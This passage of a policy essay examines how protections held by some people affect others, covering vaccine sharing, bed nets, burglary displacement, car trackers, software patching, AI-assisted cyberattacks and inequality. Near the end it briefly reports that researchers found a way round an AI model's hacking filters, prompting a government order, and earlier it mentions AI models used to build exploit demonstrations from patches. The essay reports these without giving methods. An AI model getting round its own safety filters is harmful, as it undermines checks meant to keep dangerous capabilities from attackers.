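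The best division of doses also depends on how the countries differ. Wagner, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccine nationalism and the dynamics and control of SARS-CoV-2*, modelled two regions, one of which controls the vaccine supply and can give part of it to the other. When the regions were alike, sharing never increased total long-run infections and often lowered them. Doses beyond one region's herd immunity threshold prevent few infections there, while the other region may still be far below its threshold.

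The result can reverse when the regions differ. If the disease spreads less easily in the receiving region, the fewest people fall ill when the supplier keeps more than half the vaccine. Sharing also does little good if supplies are small, immunity fades quickly and the disease spreads faster in the receiving region. Wagner and colleagues found that hoarding looks much better for the supplier when the model leaves out travel and new variants. With both included, a hoarding supplier had many more infections, though still slightly fewer than with equal sharing. The regions were hypothetical, so the study shows which conditions matter but not how often they occur.

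### Bed nets and the neighbours

Field trials of bed nets test more directly how much a defence protects people who do not have it. A net treated with insecticide keeps mosquitoes off the sleeper and kills many that touch it. If enough mosquitoes die, people nearby get fewer infectious bites.

In a trial in western Kenya in the late 1990s, researchers gave treated bed nets to randomly chosen villages while other villages waited. The trial's mortality report, *Efficacy of permethrin treated bed nets* (2003), covers 1,722 deaths of children under five. Hawley, Phillips-Howard and colleagues then analysed where families in one of the trial areas lived (*Community-wide effects of permethrin-treated bed nets on child mortality and malaria morbidity*, 2003). Homes without nets but within 300 metres of homes with them had lower child mortality and less anaemia, and this protection was about as strong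 as inside the villages with nets. It was stronger where more of the nearby homes had nets. Hawley and colleagues infer that, at high coverage, nets work mainly by reducing the mosquito population over a whole area.

A trial in northern Ghana supports the same conclusion. In *Spatial Effects of Permethrin-Impregnated Bed Nets on Child Mortality* (2019), Jarvis, Multerer and colleagues reanalysed its data from 96 areas, half of which had received nets. Child mortality was 17 per cent lower in the areas with nets. They also redrew the boundaries so that homes just outside these areas counted as having nets. If nets helped only their owners, this should have made the nets look less effective, but moving the boundaries outwards by up to about 400 metres made them look more effective. The nearby homes were evidently benefiting too, so simply comparing areas with and without nets understates the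 nets' effect.

Not every study has found that nets protect people who don't use them. In a Gambian study, people without nets in villages that used them had more malaria than people in villages without any. Unwin, Sherrard-Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the direct and indirect protection provided by insecticide treated bed nets*, suggest that mosquitoes moving between the villages may explain this. In their own transmission model, people without nets gain some protection at any level of use by others. In one example from the model, 60 per cent of a population carries the malaria parasite before half of the people start using treated nets. A year later, the share has fallen in both groups, to about 33 per cent among users and 47 per cent among everyone else.

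The quality of nets can matter as much as the number in use. Many mosquitoes now survive pyrethroids, the usual insecticides on nets. Lukole, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Community benefits of mass distribution*, used data from a randomised trial in Tanzania that compared ordinary pyrethroid nets with three newer types containing a second active ingredient. Among children who slept without a net in places where more than 40 per cent of people used one, the odds of malaria were 39 to 56 per cent lower where the nets were of a newer type than where they were ordinary. The best type, which contains chlorfenapyr, may have protected children without nets better at 40 per cent use or less than ordinary nets did above 40 per cent, although the evidence is borderline.

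Lukole and colleagues chose the 40 per cent threshold beforehand rather than deriving it from the trial's results. They based it partly on earlier studies and partly on the need to have enough places on each side of the line. Earlier estimates of the net use needed to protect neighbours ranged from 15 to 85 per cent. The trial assigned types of net to places at random, but families decided who slept under them, so differences between users and non-users may have causes other than the nets.

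### Narrow coverage that is well aimed

A defence that reaches few people can stop an outbreak if it reaches those with the most contacts. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have 20 contacts a day each and the other 900 have two. A well-connected person is ten times as likely to catch a disease and, once ill, passes it to ten times as many people, so contributes 100 times as much to its spread. If R0 is 3, contacts are otherwise random and the vaccine is fully effective, vaccinating 73 of the well-connected people, about 7 per cent of the town, brings the reproduction number just below 1, which is enough to stop the outbreak. Vaccinating all 900 of the others, 90 per cent of the town, would leave it at 2.75, and the disease would keep spreading.

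Health workers rarely have a list of everyone's contacts. In 2003 the physicists Reuven Cohen, Shlomo Havlin and Daniel ben-Avraham proposed getting round this by asking randomly chosen people to name an acquaintance, then vaccinating the acquaintance. People with many contacts are more likely to be named. In the town of 1,000, a random resident has a 10 per cent chance of being well connected, compared with 53 per cent for a random contact of a resident.

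The smallpox campaign originally aimed for 80 per cent coverage, according to *Global control of COVID-19*. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for that. He used missionaries with radios to locate cases, and concentrated the vaccine there and where the disease was likely to spread next. The outbreak stopped. The method developed into ring vaccination, in which health workers isolate each patient and vaccinate the people around them. It became central to the eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared in 1980. A randomised trial in Guinea in 2015 tested ring vaccination against Ebola. Among contacts vaccinated immediately, no cases appeared from the tenth day onwards, while cases continued in rings where vaccination was delayed by three weeks.

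Ring vaccination needs few doses. If a city of a million has 50 cases and each has 40 contacts, vaccinating every contact takes 2,000 doses, enough for 0.2 per cent of the population. The herd immunity calculation still applies, but to the infections that patients would otherwise cause. With an R0 of 3, health workers have to prevent more than two-thirds of these onward infections. If they find 90 per cent of patients in time, reach 90 per cent of each patient's contacts, and have a vaccine that works for 95 per cent of people, they prevent 77 per cent. If they find only 70 per cent of patients, they prevent 60 per cent of onward infections and the outbreak grows.

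Smallpox suited ring vaccination because patients had an unmistakable rash, rarely infected anyone before they fell ill, and could often be traced before their contacts became infectious. The vaccine also worked if given within a few days of exposure. Covid spreads before symptoms appear, and many carriers never notice that they are ill, so contacts are often vaccinated too late. Although the smallpox vaccine could be narrowly distributed, the search for cases had to cover every district where the disease might be, including those with no clinic.

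## When protecting some people moves harm to others

One person's protection can help other people, harm them or make no difference to them. A treated bed net helps the neighbours by killing mosquitoes that would otherwise have bitten them. A lock can harm them, because a burglar may try the house next door instead. The sprinklers in the rich half of the divided city make no difference to other people. Criminologists call the movement of attacks from protected targets to unprotected ones displacement. It matters for the coverage statement because a defence that only moves attacks elsewhere can protect its owners completely without reducing total harm.

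### A thousand shops and a hundred burglaries

Suppose 1,000 shops suffer 100 burglaries a year between them, so each has a 10 per cent risk. Half the shops then buy perfect protection. The effect on the other half depends on whether burglars can see which shops are protected, and on what they do next.

If 1,000 shops suffer 100 burglaries a year, each has a 10 per cent risk. When half of them install protection that always works, the effect on the other 500 depends on whether burglars can see it. If the protection is visible, like a steel shutter, and burglars always switch to an unprotected shop, the total stays at 100 and the risk to unprotected shops doubles to 20 per cent. If it is hidden, burglars still choose shops at random and fail half the time, so the total falls to 50 and the risk to unprotected shops stays at 10 per cent. Burglars who keep failing may also decide that burglary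 is no longer worthwhile. If they make only 60 attempts a year, 30 succeed, and the risk to unprotected shops falls to 6 per cent.

| Half the shops protected | Successful burglaries | Risk to each unprotected shop |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, all deflected burglars switch | 100 | 20% |
| Visible, half of them switch | 75 | 15% |
| Hidden, burglars carry on as before | 50 | 10% |
| Hidden, burglars make 40% fewer attempts | 30 | 6% |

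If burglars always switch to a shop without shutters, adding shutters doesn't reduce the total number of burglaries until every shop has them. With 900 shops shuttered, the other 100 can each expect one burglary a year, so the total is still 100. In this case the coverage statement is literally true, and "widely" means everywhere, as it did for the dyke.

Shopkeepers would still buy shutters at £80 a year each. If a burglary costs £1,000, a shutter is worth £100 a year to the first shopkeeper who buys one, and £200 a year to each of the remaining shopkeepers once half the shops have them. But the first 500 shutters together cost £40,000 a year and prevent no burglaries.

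The total harm from burglary depends on how much each victim loses and how easily they can recover, as well as on the number of burglaries. If burglars move from jewellers who lose £5,000 a time to cafés that lose £200, total harm falls even though the number of burglaries does not. Total harm may rise if they move from a chain store with good insurance to a family that cannot replace what it loses.

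### Why private and common interests part

*Private security and the public safety* (Clotfelter, 1978) discussed how one potential victim's reasons for preventing crime can differ from those of victims as a group. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) developed the idea in a model of household precautions. These can send a thief to another house (diversion), reduce what a thief who gets in can take (theft reduction), or make theft less rewarding overall, so that thieves do less of it (deterrence).

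In the model a household spends *x* on precautions. A thief enters with probability *p* and takes *s*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, so the household's expected cost is *p* × *s*(*x*) + *x*. If thieves cannot see the precaution, the household treats *p* as fixed, because one house among thousands has no noticeable effect on how much thieves steal in general. It spends until −*p* × *s*′(*x*) = 1, when the last pound spent prevents one pound of expected loss. If all households chose *x* together, they would also count the fall in *p* as *x* rises, and spend until −*p*′(*x*) × *s*(*x*) − *p*(*x*) × *s*′(*x*) = 1. The extra term is deterrence, which a household acting alone ignores.

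Suppose each house has a 10 per cent risk of burglary each year and a burglar takes £1,000, so the expected loss is £100 a year. A hidden safe costs £60 a year and halves what the burglar can take. Someone who buys one alone saves only £50 a year, so nobody buys one. But if everyone had a safe and the risk of burglary fell to 6 per cent as a result, each household's expected loss would drop to £30 a year, saving it £70 for the £60 it spent.

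Iron bars on windows can instead lead homeowners to spend too much on protection. Suppose a burglary costs the owner £1,000, and bars costing £80 cut the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent by sending burglars to other houses. The bars save the owner £90 on average, so they are worth buying. Once every house has bars, burglars have no easier house to go to. If the risk for each house then falls only to 5 per cent, everyone has paid £80 to save £50. Nobody dares remove their bars, because theirs would then be the only easy house on the street.

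Shavell proves that households acting alone always buy less hidden protection than they would choose jointly. With visible protection, they may buy too much or too little, depending on whether diversion or deterrence is stronger. Hotte and Van Ypersele, in *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*, find that visible protection always harms others in their model.

Shavell's own measure of social cost counts the cost of precautions and the thieves' effort but leaves out the stolen goods, on the ground that theft only transfers them. The victims' joint interest is a closer measure of collective safety, which concerns harm to the people at risk.

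### A hidden tracker in American cars

LoJack is a radio transmitter about the size of a pack of cards that installers hide in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. American cars with LoJack carried no sticker, so thieves could not tell which ones had it.

Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt measured how LoJack affected everyone else in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). The lecture slides *Lojack* describe their data, which cover 57 cities with populations above 250,000 from 1981 to 1994. LoJack needed an agreement with the police in each place, so it reached cities at different times, which let Ayres and Levitt compare cities with and without it.

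They found that every three LoJacks in central cities prevented about one car theft a year. That is far more than the fitted cars alone could account for, since thieves steal only a small share of cars in any year and a LoJack does not make its own car less likely to be stolen. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that thefts fell by 50 per cent in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35 per cent in Newark and by almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles, although these raw figures include the effect of anything else that changed in those years. Other crimes did not change appreciably, so car thieves do not seem to have switched to them.

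Only about 2 per cent of cars in a city had a LoJack transmitter five years after the device arrived there. It could still have a large effect because a few workshops, known as chop shops, take apart many stolen cars for their parts. If 3 per cent of cars have a transmitter, a chop shop that handles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of receiving at least one of them, and the police may trace it to the shop. At 100 cars a year, the chance is 95 per cent. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops.

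This is one of the clearest counterexamples to the coverage statement. It also shows why a market may not supply even narrow coverage. Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of an additional LoJack was up to 15 times its cost, but that its buyer received less than a tenth of that benefit.

### The same tracker, advertised

In Mexico, Ford had an exclusive agreement to install LoJack for free in certain models sold in certain states. The programme began in Jalisco in 2001, spread to three more states in 2002, and eventually covered nine models. Ford's dealers advertised it heavily, so thieves could tell from the model and the state which new cars to avoid.

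*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) uses insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare the theft risk for each group of cars before and after the LoJack programme started, allowing for the trend in each state. Thefts of protected cars fell by 48 per cent. Thefts of the same models rose by 52 per cent in states without LoJack, and by 156 per cent in the nearest of these states, those within 320 kilometres.

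A measure can reduce total harm considerably and still be very bad for the people it leaves out. Protected cars had about 119 fewer thefts a year, while the same models elsewhere had 22 more, so displacement cancelled only 18 per cent of the reduction. But it raised the unprotected owners' risk by half, because this small group had been losing only 42 cars a year.

Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear change in thefts of other models, which fits a trade in spare parts, where a thief needs a particular model. But those estimates are imprecise. For other models in the LoJack states, the best estimate is 298 fewer thefts a year, with a standard error of 236, so any spillover there could easily be larger than the 22 thefts that moved across state borders.

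### A device that the law required

An engine immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, which stops thieves from hot-wiring it. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. Manufacturers began fitting them before the deadline, and the share of new Dutch cars with one rose from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998.

*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) followed 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. It compared cars built before and after immobilisers became standard in each model, allowing for the car's age and the calendar year. An immobiliser reduced the risk of theft by 72 per cent. The risk for older cars without one was 26 per cent higher once protected cars were on the market, although this estimate is imprecise.

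The working paper subtracts one figure from the other to get a net reduction of 46 per cent. This method is rough because it weights both groups of cars equally, however many cars are in each. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net reduction at 40 per cent and calculates that preventing one theft meant fitting immobilisers to 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in total.

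Displacement also ended naturally here, because drivers scrapped some of the old, unprotected cars every year and these targets gradually disappeared. Thieves eventually learned to start a car without the key by reprogramming its electronics, but learning this took them about ten years, and the method needed more skill than joining wires.

### Why the results differ

Bank guards are another visible defence. *When defense is not a public good* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a study by Vikram Maheshri and Giovanni Mastrobuoni, who had the dates and places of all Italian bank robberies over a decade and of every hiring and firing of a bank guard. According to the post, they found that a guard made a robbery 35 to 40 per cent less likely, but that added robberies at nearby banks without guards offset more than half of this reduction.

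| Defence | Could criminals recognise protected targets? | Effect on protected targets | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack, United States | No | No direct effect on the chance of theft | Fewer thefts for everyone nearby |
| LoJack, Mexico | Yes, by model and state | Thefts down 48% | Same models in other states up 52% |
| Immobiliser, Netherlands | Partly, by the car's age | Thefts down 72% | Older cars up 26%, imprecise |
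| Guards, Italian banks | Yes | Robberies down 35–40% | Over half of the reduction moved nearby |

Visibility explains much of this pattern, and some details in the studies support that explanation. Thieves cannot see an immobiliser from the street, but they can tell a car's age from its Dutch number plate. Cars built just before the device became standard, which looked almost the same as protected ones, had a lower theft rate than older unprotected cars. In Mexico, Ford paid for only the first year of the tracking service, and about 60 per cent of owners renewed it. Thieves could not tell which owners had renewed, and the reduction in theft was nearly as large in the second year (44 per cent) as in the first (51 per cent).

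The distance to the next target also matters. A robber who avoids a guarded bank in a city may find another bank across the road, while in the countryside the next one may be an hour away. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni nevertheless conclude that society might gain from requiring guards in dense cities and restricting them in rural areas. A requirement in a city leaves robbers few unguarded banks to switch to.

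Visible protection doesn't always harm the neighbours. Since 1999, the Netherlands has required burglary-proof doors and windows in all new homes. Van Ours and Vollaard, in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime*, found that this cut the annual risk of burglary in new homes from 1.1 to 0.8 per cent. Burglars also seemed to avoid older homes next to new ones, perhaps because they gave up on the whole street.

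### Attackers who do not switch

Displacement is easy to overestimate. *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011) cites a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in particular settings. The review found that displacement was about as likely as its opposite, a benefit that spreads to unprotected targets. When displacement did occur, it was usually smaller than the direct effect.

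One reason is that a thief who knows how to hot-wire a car has to learn something new to steal one with an immobiliser, or take up another crime. Another is that owners tend to guard the best targets most closely. Banks spend more on security than travel agencies, so a robber who gives up on banks has to settle for less money, and some robbers will stop. In *The Great American Car Crime Decline*, Farrell found that thefts of cars with immobilisers in the United States fell by 80 per cent relative to a matched group. Thefts of secure new cars fell first and those of older cars followed, which is hard to reconcile with lasting, large-scale displacement.

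The review is strong evidence that not every attacker switches, but weaker evidence about any one defence, because an average over so many measures can hide cases like the Italian banks. Protection can also burden other people even when no criminal moves. Cook and MacDonald report that American police answered 36 million false burglar alarms in 2000, at a public cost of $1.8 billion.

Switching targets is easier online in one respect, because attackers can reach a company on another continent as readily as one next door. But an attack that exploits a flaw in one program works only on organisations that use that program, much as the Mexican thieves needed parts for particular models. A spy who wants the files of one ministry has no other target to switch to.

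### Organisations that were not worth attacking

For many organisations, new attacks may be a greater danger than attacks diverted from other targets. Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone argue this in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, presented in August 2025. They focus on what they call trailing-edge organisations, which have old software, few security staff and slow repairs. Such organisations are common. In UK government figures from 2025 that they cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

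Murphy and Stone think that most of these organisations have escaped serious attack because skilled attackers are scarce. Many people with the right skills can earn a good living legally, and those who turn to crime risk arrest. Those who do become attackers have limited time and spend it on whatever earns them the most.

Suppose an attack costs £5,000 in skilled labour. A large company would pay a ransom of £200,000, but the attack has a one in twenty chance of success, so the attacker can expect £10,000. A dental practice would pay £10,000 and the attack would work three times in ten, for an expected £3,000. The attacker leaves the practice alone even though it is much easier to break into. If AI cuts the cost of an attack to £500, both are worth attacking.

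AI could lower the cost of attacks by doing work that used to need a person at each step, and by letting untrained people attempt them. Murphy and Stone expect it to reduce the risk of arrest too. Investigators often identify attackers by their working hours, habits and favourite tools, and an AI system leaves fewer such traces.

The paper takes its account of offence and defence from Garfinkel and Dafoe, who show that rising investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. This happens because an attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, and a fixed system has a limited number of flaws. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds the same share of them. If both find 10 per cent, the attacker has a 61 per cent chance of holding at least one flaw that the defender has not repaired. That chance rises to 94 per cent if both find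 50 per cent of the flaws, and falls to 9 per cent if both find 99 per cent.

Trailing-edge organisations may never reach the later stage. If the defender still finds 10 per cent of the flaws while an attacker using AI finds 90 per cent, the attacker is almost certain to get in. Murphy and Stone accept that AI will also help defenders, for instance by listing forgotten machines, checking code and spotting intruders. But each organisation has to fit these tools into its own systems, which takes money and staff that trailing-edge organisations lack. Such organisations benefit most easily when a supplier makes the improvement for them.

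The attacker has not given up on the large company, so the dental practice's new risk is not displacement. Attackers who are short of time may move to the practice when the company improves its security. But if attacks take almost no time or money, attackers will try both, and the practice's risk will hardly depend on what the company does. Displacement would then matter less. Protecting each additional organisation would reduce total harm, as in the example of the five separate shops, but those without protection could no longer rely on being overlooked.

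Murphy and Stone support their forecast with economic reasoning, surveys of security practice and past incidents, but they don't count attacks by size of victim. A rising share of attacks on small organisations would be ambiguous, since both displacement and cheaper attacks would produce it. The number of attacks on well-defended organisations would distinguish the two, because it should fall under displacement and hold steady or rise if attacks have only become cheaper. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026) that progress in the most capable AI models was changing the risk for all organisations.

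### What a patch does to those who wait

A software update that repairs a flaw, known as a patch, can harm people who do not install it. The maker has to tell users which versions are at risk and roughly what is wrong, and anyone can compare the program before and after the repair. Users who install the patch are safe from that flaw, but the rest are at greater risk because many more attackers now know where it is.

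Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program with a flaw that one criminal gang has found. Each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being attacked in any month, so the gang attacks about one organisation a month. The maker publishes a patch, and 800 organisations install it immediately. Other criminals learn about the flaw by studying the patch, and the monthly risk to the remaining 200 rises to 3 per cent. About six of them are attacked in the first month, so total harm has risen even though four-fifths of the organisations are now protected.

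In general, if publication multiplies the risk to organisations without the patch by *m*, total harm falls only if fewer than one in *m* lack it. Here the threshold is about 33 of the 1,000 organisations, so coverage has to reach roughly 97 per cent. Keeping the patch secret would leave all 1,000 exposed, with no remedy, to anyone else who found the flaw, so this is not a good argument for secrecy. But it does mean a patch's benefit depends heavily on how quickly people install it.

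AI reduces the time organisations have to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw. If half of the remaining unpatched organisations install the patch every two weeks, 95 per cent are still exposed after one day and 25 per cent after four weeks. An attacker who needs one day instead of four weeks to exploit the flaw therefore finds nearly four times as many exposed organisations, even though defenders are patching as quickly as before.

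According to Murphy and Stone, many attacks in the past began only after a researcher had published a working demonstration, because the official notice did not give attackers enough detail. They describe a researcher who used GPT-4 to produce such a demonstration from a published patch. One of the two authors did something similar with Claude Sonnet 3.5 for several serious flaws in a matter of hours. Far more capable models have since replaced both.

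The WannaCry attack of 2017 showed how much harm can follow when people delay installing a patch. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and computers with the patch were immune. It still infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, while the attackers collected only about $250,000. The attackers did not need to work out the flaw from the patch, because a method of exploiting it that hackers had obtained from the US National Security Agency became public about a month after Microsoft released the patch.

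Organisations sometimes install patches late for reasons other than neglect. The credit agency Equifax began patching within days of a warning in March 2017, but missed an old application that wasn't on any list. Two months later, attackers got in through it and took records on about 148 million Americans, most of whom had no say in how Equifax ran its computers. As with the airlines and their transferred baggage, much of the harm fell on others.

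Faster repairs by software makers would not solve this problem. Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, reports that makers already meet its deadline of roughly 90 days for about 97 per cent of the flaws it finds. The delay comes afterwards, while users test and install each patch. A large batch of patches, such as those from the AI-assisted Project Glasswing in 2026, gives them more to do. Even prompt installation may not be enough if a patch draws attention to similar flaws. In 2025 Microsoft repaired a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and within days Chinese state hackers were exploiting a related flaw that had no patch yet.

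Some users cannot install a patch until somebody else acts. When researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in a widely used encryption library in 2014, people who ran their own web servers could update them quickly. Owners of industrial control systems and network equipment that used the same library had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product, and they never received a fix if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

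## How a defence held by a few can widen inequality

Delays in patching leave some organisations less safe than others. Owocki's inequality statement concerns gaps of this kind, but he does not explain how a defence held by a few would cause them. A plausible version of the argument has four premises:

1. The protection makes its holders much safer.
2. Price or permission keeps some people from having it.
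3. Those people gain little from the holders' protection, or lose by it.
4. The gap in safety turns into a gap in wealth or power.

"Inequality" can refer to very different outcomes here. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 households, each with an expected loss of 10 a year, buy a protection that cuts each buyer's expected loss to 1.

| Effect on the other 900 households | Loss per holder | Loss per other household | Total |
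|---|---|---|---|
| They become safer | 1 | 8 | 7,300 |
| Nothing changes for them | 1 | 10 | 9,100 |
| They become less safe | 1 | 12 | 10,900 |

Treated bed nets are an example of the table's first row, the sprinklers in the divided city of the second, and visible shutters of the third. A gap opens between holders and other households in all three cases, but total harm exceeds the original 10,000 only in the third. The holders save 900 between them, so total harm rises only if the other households lose more than 1 each on average. Inequality and collective safety increase together in the first two rows, although Owocki's phrase "inequality rather than collective safety" suggests a choice between them.

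### Testing the premises

A defence held by a few may be less useful than its exclusiveness suggests, and those without it would then lose little. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that people may come to see early access to an AI model as better in itself, although tests before release are a poor guide to how useful the model will be in a real operation.

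High prices and lack of permission exclude different people. A subsidy can help a household that cannot afford an alarm, and the price may fall anyway. But even a rich bank in Frankfurt cannot buy a tool that the American government has forbidden the seller to supply.

Whether outsiders gain or lose varies so much between defences that nobody can settle the third premise in general.

Unequal safety leads to unequal wealth through repeated losses. Suppose two shopkeepers each have £100,000, which grows by 4 per cent a year. One loses an average of 3 per cent a year to burglars. The other pays 1 per cent a year for protection and loses nothing. After 20 years they have about £122,000 and £181,000. Insurance would spread out the first shopkeeper's losses but would not close the gap, because the premium would reflect the higher risk. If protection cost 3 per cent a year, the two would end up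 equally rich, though the second would still be safer.

The argument also depends on the people who hold the defence already being better off. When a health service gives its first doses of a vaccine to the people most likely to die, the gap in safety narrows even though few people have the defence. Similarly, ten panic alarms reduce inequality if they go to the ten shops that are robbed most often.

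### A gap that harms nobody

Suppose all four premises hold, but the others are no worse off than before. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to doubt that anything bad has happened. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it is an improvement in at least one respect, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would then be better in one way, even though it would help no blind person. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. In the middle row of the table, confiscating the protection of the 100 households would close the gap, but it would leave each of them 9 a year worse off and benefit nobody.

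Some egalitarians, such as Larry Temkin, accept that levelling down can be better in one respect. Temkin replied that equality is one value among several, so levelling down can still be much worse overall. He also rejected the objection's assumption that nothing can be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone.

Parfit set out an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Protecting 100 rich households is then an improvement, but a smaller one than giving the same protection to 100 poor households. This view supports wide distribution without treating inequality itself as a harm.

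The objection applies only to the view that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit accepted that inequality can also be bad for its effects, such as putting some people in the power of others. So anyone who finds the objection convincing has to argue against a narrowly held defence by showing that it has such effects, or that the same money could have protected people who needed it more.

Unequal access may even help the people who at first go without. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that many new goods reach most people only because the rich bought them first and paid for the early mistakes. Suppose an air filter costs £1,000 when its maker has sold 1,000, and the cost falls by a fifth each time total production doubles. After ten doublings, or about a million filters, it costs £107. If the expensive early filters had been banned for the sake of equality, the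 cheap ones would not have been made.

This reply works best for manufactured goods and lasting dangers. Security guards do not become much cheaper as more people hire them. In a pandemic, a vaccine that becomes affordable after two years comes too late for many people, as happened in the poorer countries that waited for Covid doses. A falling price also does not help people whose own government, or another country's, forbids the purchase.

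### When the protected stop paying for everyone else

Private protection can harm people who don't have it by weakening public protection, even if it doesn't divert burglars to their homes. Suppose 100 households vote each year on a street patrol that costs each of them £100. The patrol is worth £150 to a household without private guards and £60 to a household with them. When 40 households have guards, the vote is 60 to 40 to keep the patrol. Once 51 have guards, the majority votes to abolish it. The guarded households then gain a net £40 each, or £2,040 in all, while the other 49 lose a net £50 each, or £2,450.

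In his 1991 essay "Secession of the Successful", Robert Reich argued that the richest Americans were moving into enclaves with their own guards, roads and parks, and becoming less willing to pay for everyone else's. Residents of such places often complain that they pay twice for the same services. New Jersey law gives them some relief by requiring towns either to provide private communities with services such as snow clearing and street lighting or to reimburse them.

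Economists have found some support for Reich's worry. In *Private Government* (1998), Robert Helsley and William Strange modelled a public authority that provides less once a private association can make up the difference. In a 2008 study of Californian cities, Ron Cheung found that local governments spent less as private planned communities spread. But lower spending does not prove that outsiders lost protection, because a council may cut only the services that private communities now provide for themselves.

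Private guards can also help households without them for a time. In the town with 40 guarded households, all 100 still pay for the patrol, but the guarded ones probably call on it less, which leaves it more time for the rest. The harm begins when the guarded households have enough votes or influence to cut the patrol.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises a similar concern about computer security. It warns that efforts to keep powerful AI models from attackers draw money and attention away from repairing software and strengthening networks. It also notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget, but does not show that those efforts led to the proposed cut.

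### A shield for the attacker

A defence can also free its owner to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the problem in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they arm in turn. Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. A border fortress cannot advance into the neighbouring country. If defence is also easier than attack, the neighbour can build a fortress too and both states can be secure.

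Nuclear weapons reverse this reasoning. Each side refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate against its cities, so a shield over one side's cities removes that side's restraint. Suppose two states have 1,000 warheads each and a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of the victim's. The victim could still fire 100 in return, enough to deter the attack. If one state then gets a shield that stops 95 per cent of incoming warheads, a full attack of 1,000 would still land 50 warheads, enough to ruin the country, but the 100 that survive a surprise attack would land only five. The shield is therefore most useful to a state that strikes first.

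If both states have the shield, only 50 of the attacker's 1,000 warheads arrive, and they destroy about 45 of the victim's. The victim fires back with its remaining 955, and about 48 get through. Deterrence largely returns, so in this example the danger comes from only one side having the shield.

A promise to share a defence later does little for a rival who doubts the promise and has to plan for the years before the defence is shared. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. When Ronald Reagan later wanted to build a missile shield, he offered to share the technology. Mikhail Gorbachev replied at their 1986 summit in Reykjavik that the Americans would not even share equipment for dairies.

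A bunker raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A leader who expects to survive a war underground may be more willing to start one, and a rival who sees the bunker under construction may attack before it is finished. Most defences do not make their owners freer to attack. That happens only when the owner has the means to attack and was held back by fear of retaliation, and neither is true of a family with a bed net.

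### Costly weapons and costly defences

George Orwell argued in "You and the Atom Bomb" (October 1945) that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles and longbows as democratic ones. Since very few countries could afford atomic bombs, he expected two or three giant states to dominate the world in a permanent "cold war".

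The argument applies only partly to defences, because an expensive sewer does not let its owner threaten everybody else as an expensive weapon does. Medieval town walls were also costly, but many sheltered citizens who governed themselves and controlled the gate.

An expensive defence can still have the effect Orwell feared, because it can make a cheap weapon useless. He added that a simple weapon gives "claws to the weak" only as long as there is no answer to it. Armoured vehicles are an answer to rifles, and a government that has them can ignore an armed crowd that would once have made it hesitate.

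Control of supply is a more common source of power. Suppose a lord builds an aqueduct that brings clean water, and the villagers let their wells collapse. The lord can then demand higher payments or obedience, because if he closes the sluice, the villagers will have less water than they had before the aqueduct was built. They are better off while the water flows, so they may not notice how dependent they have become.

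### The export order of June 2026

In June 2026, a government showed that it could cut off access to a defence of this kind. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong filters against dangerous requests, especially ones about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small number of approved defenders in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way round some of Fable's filters, and the US government learned of their report.

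On the afternoon of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

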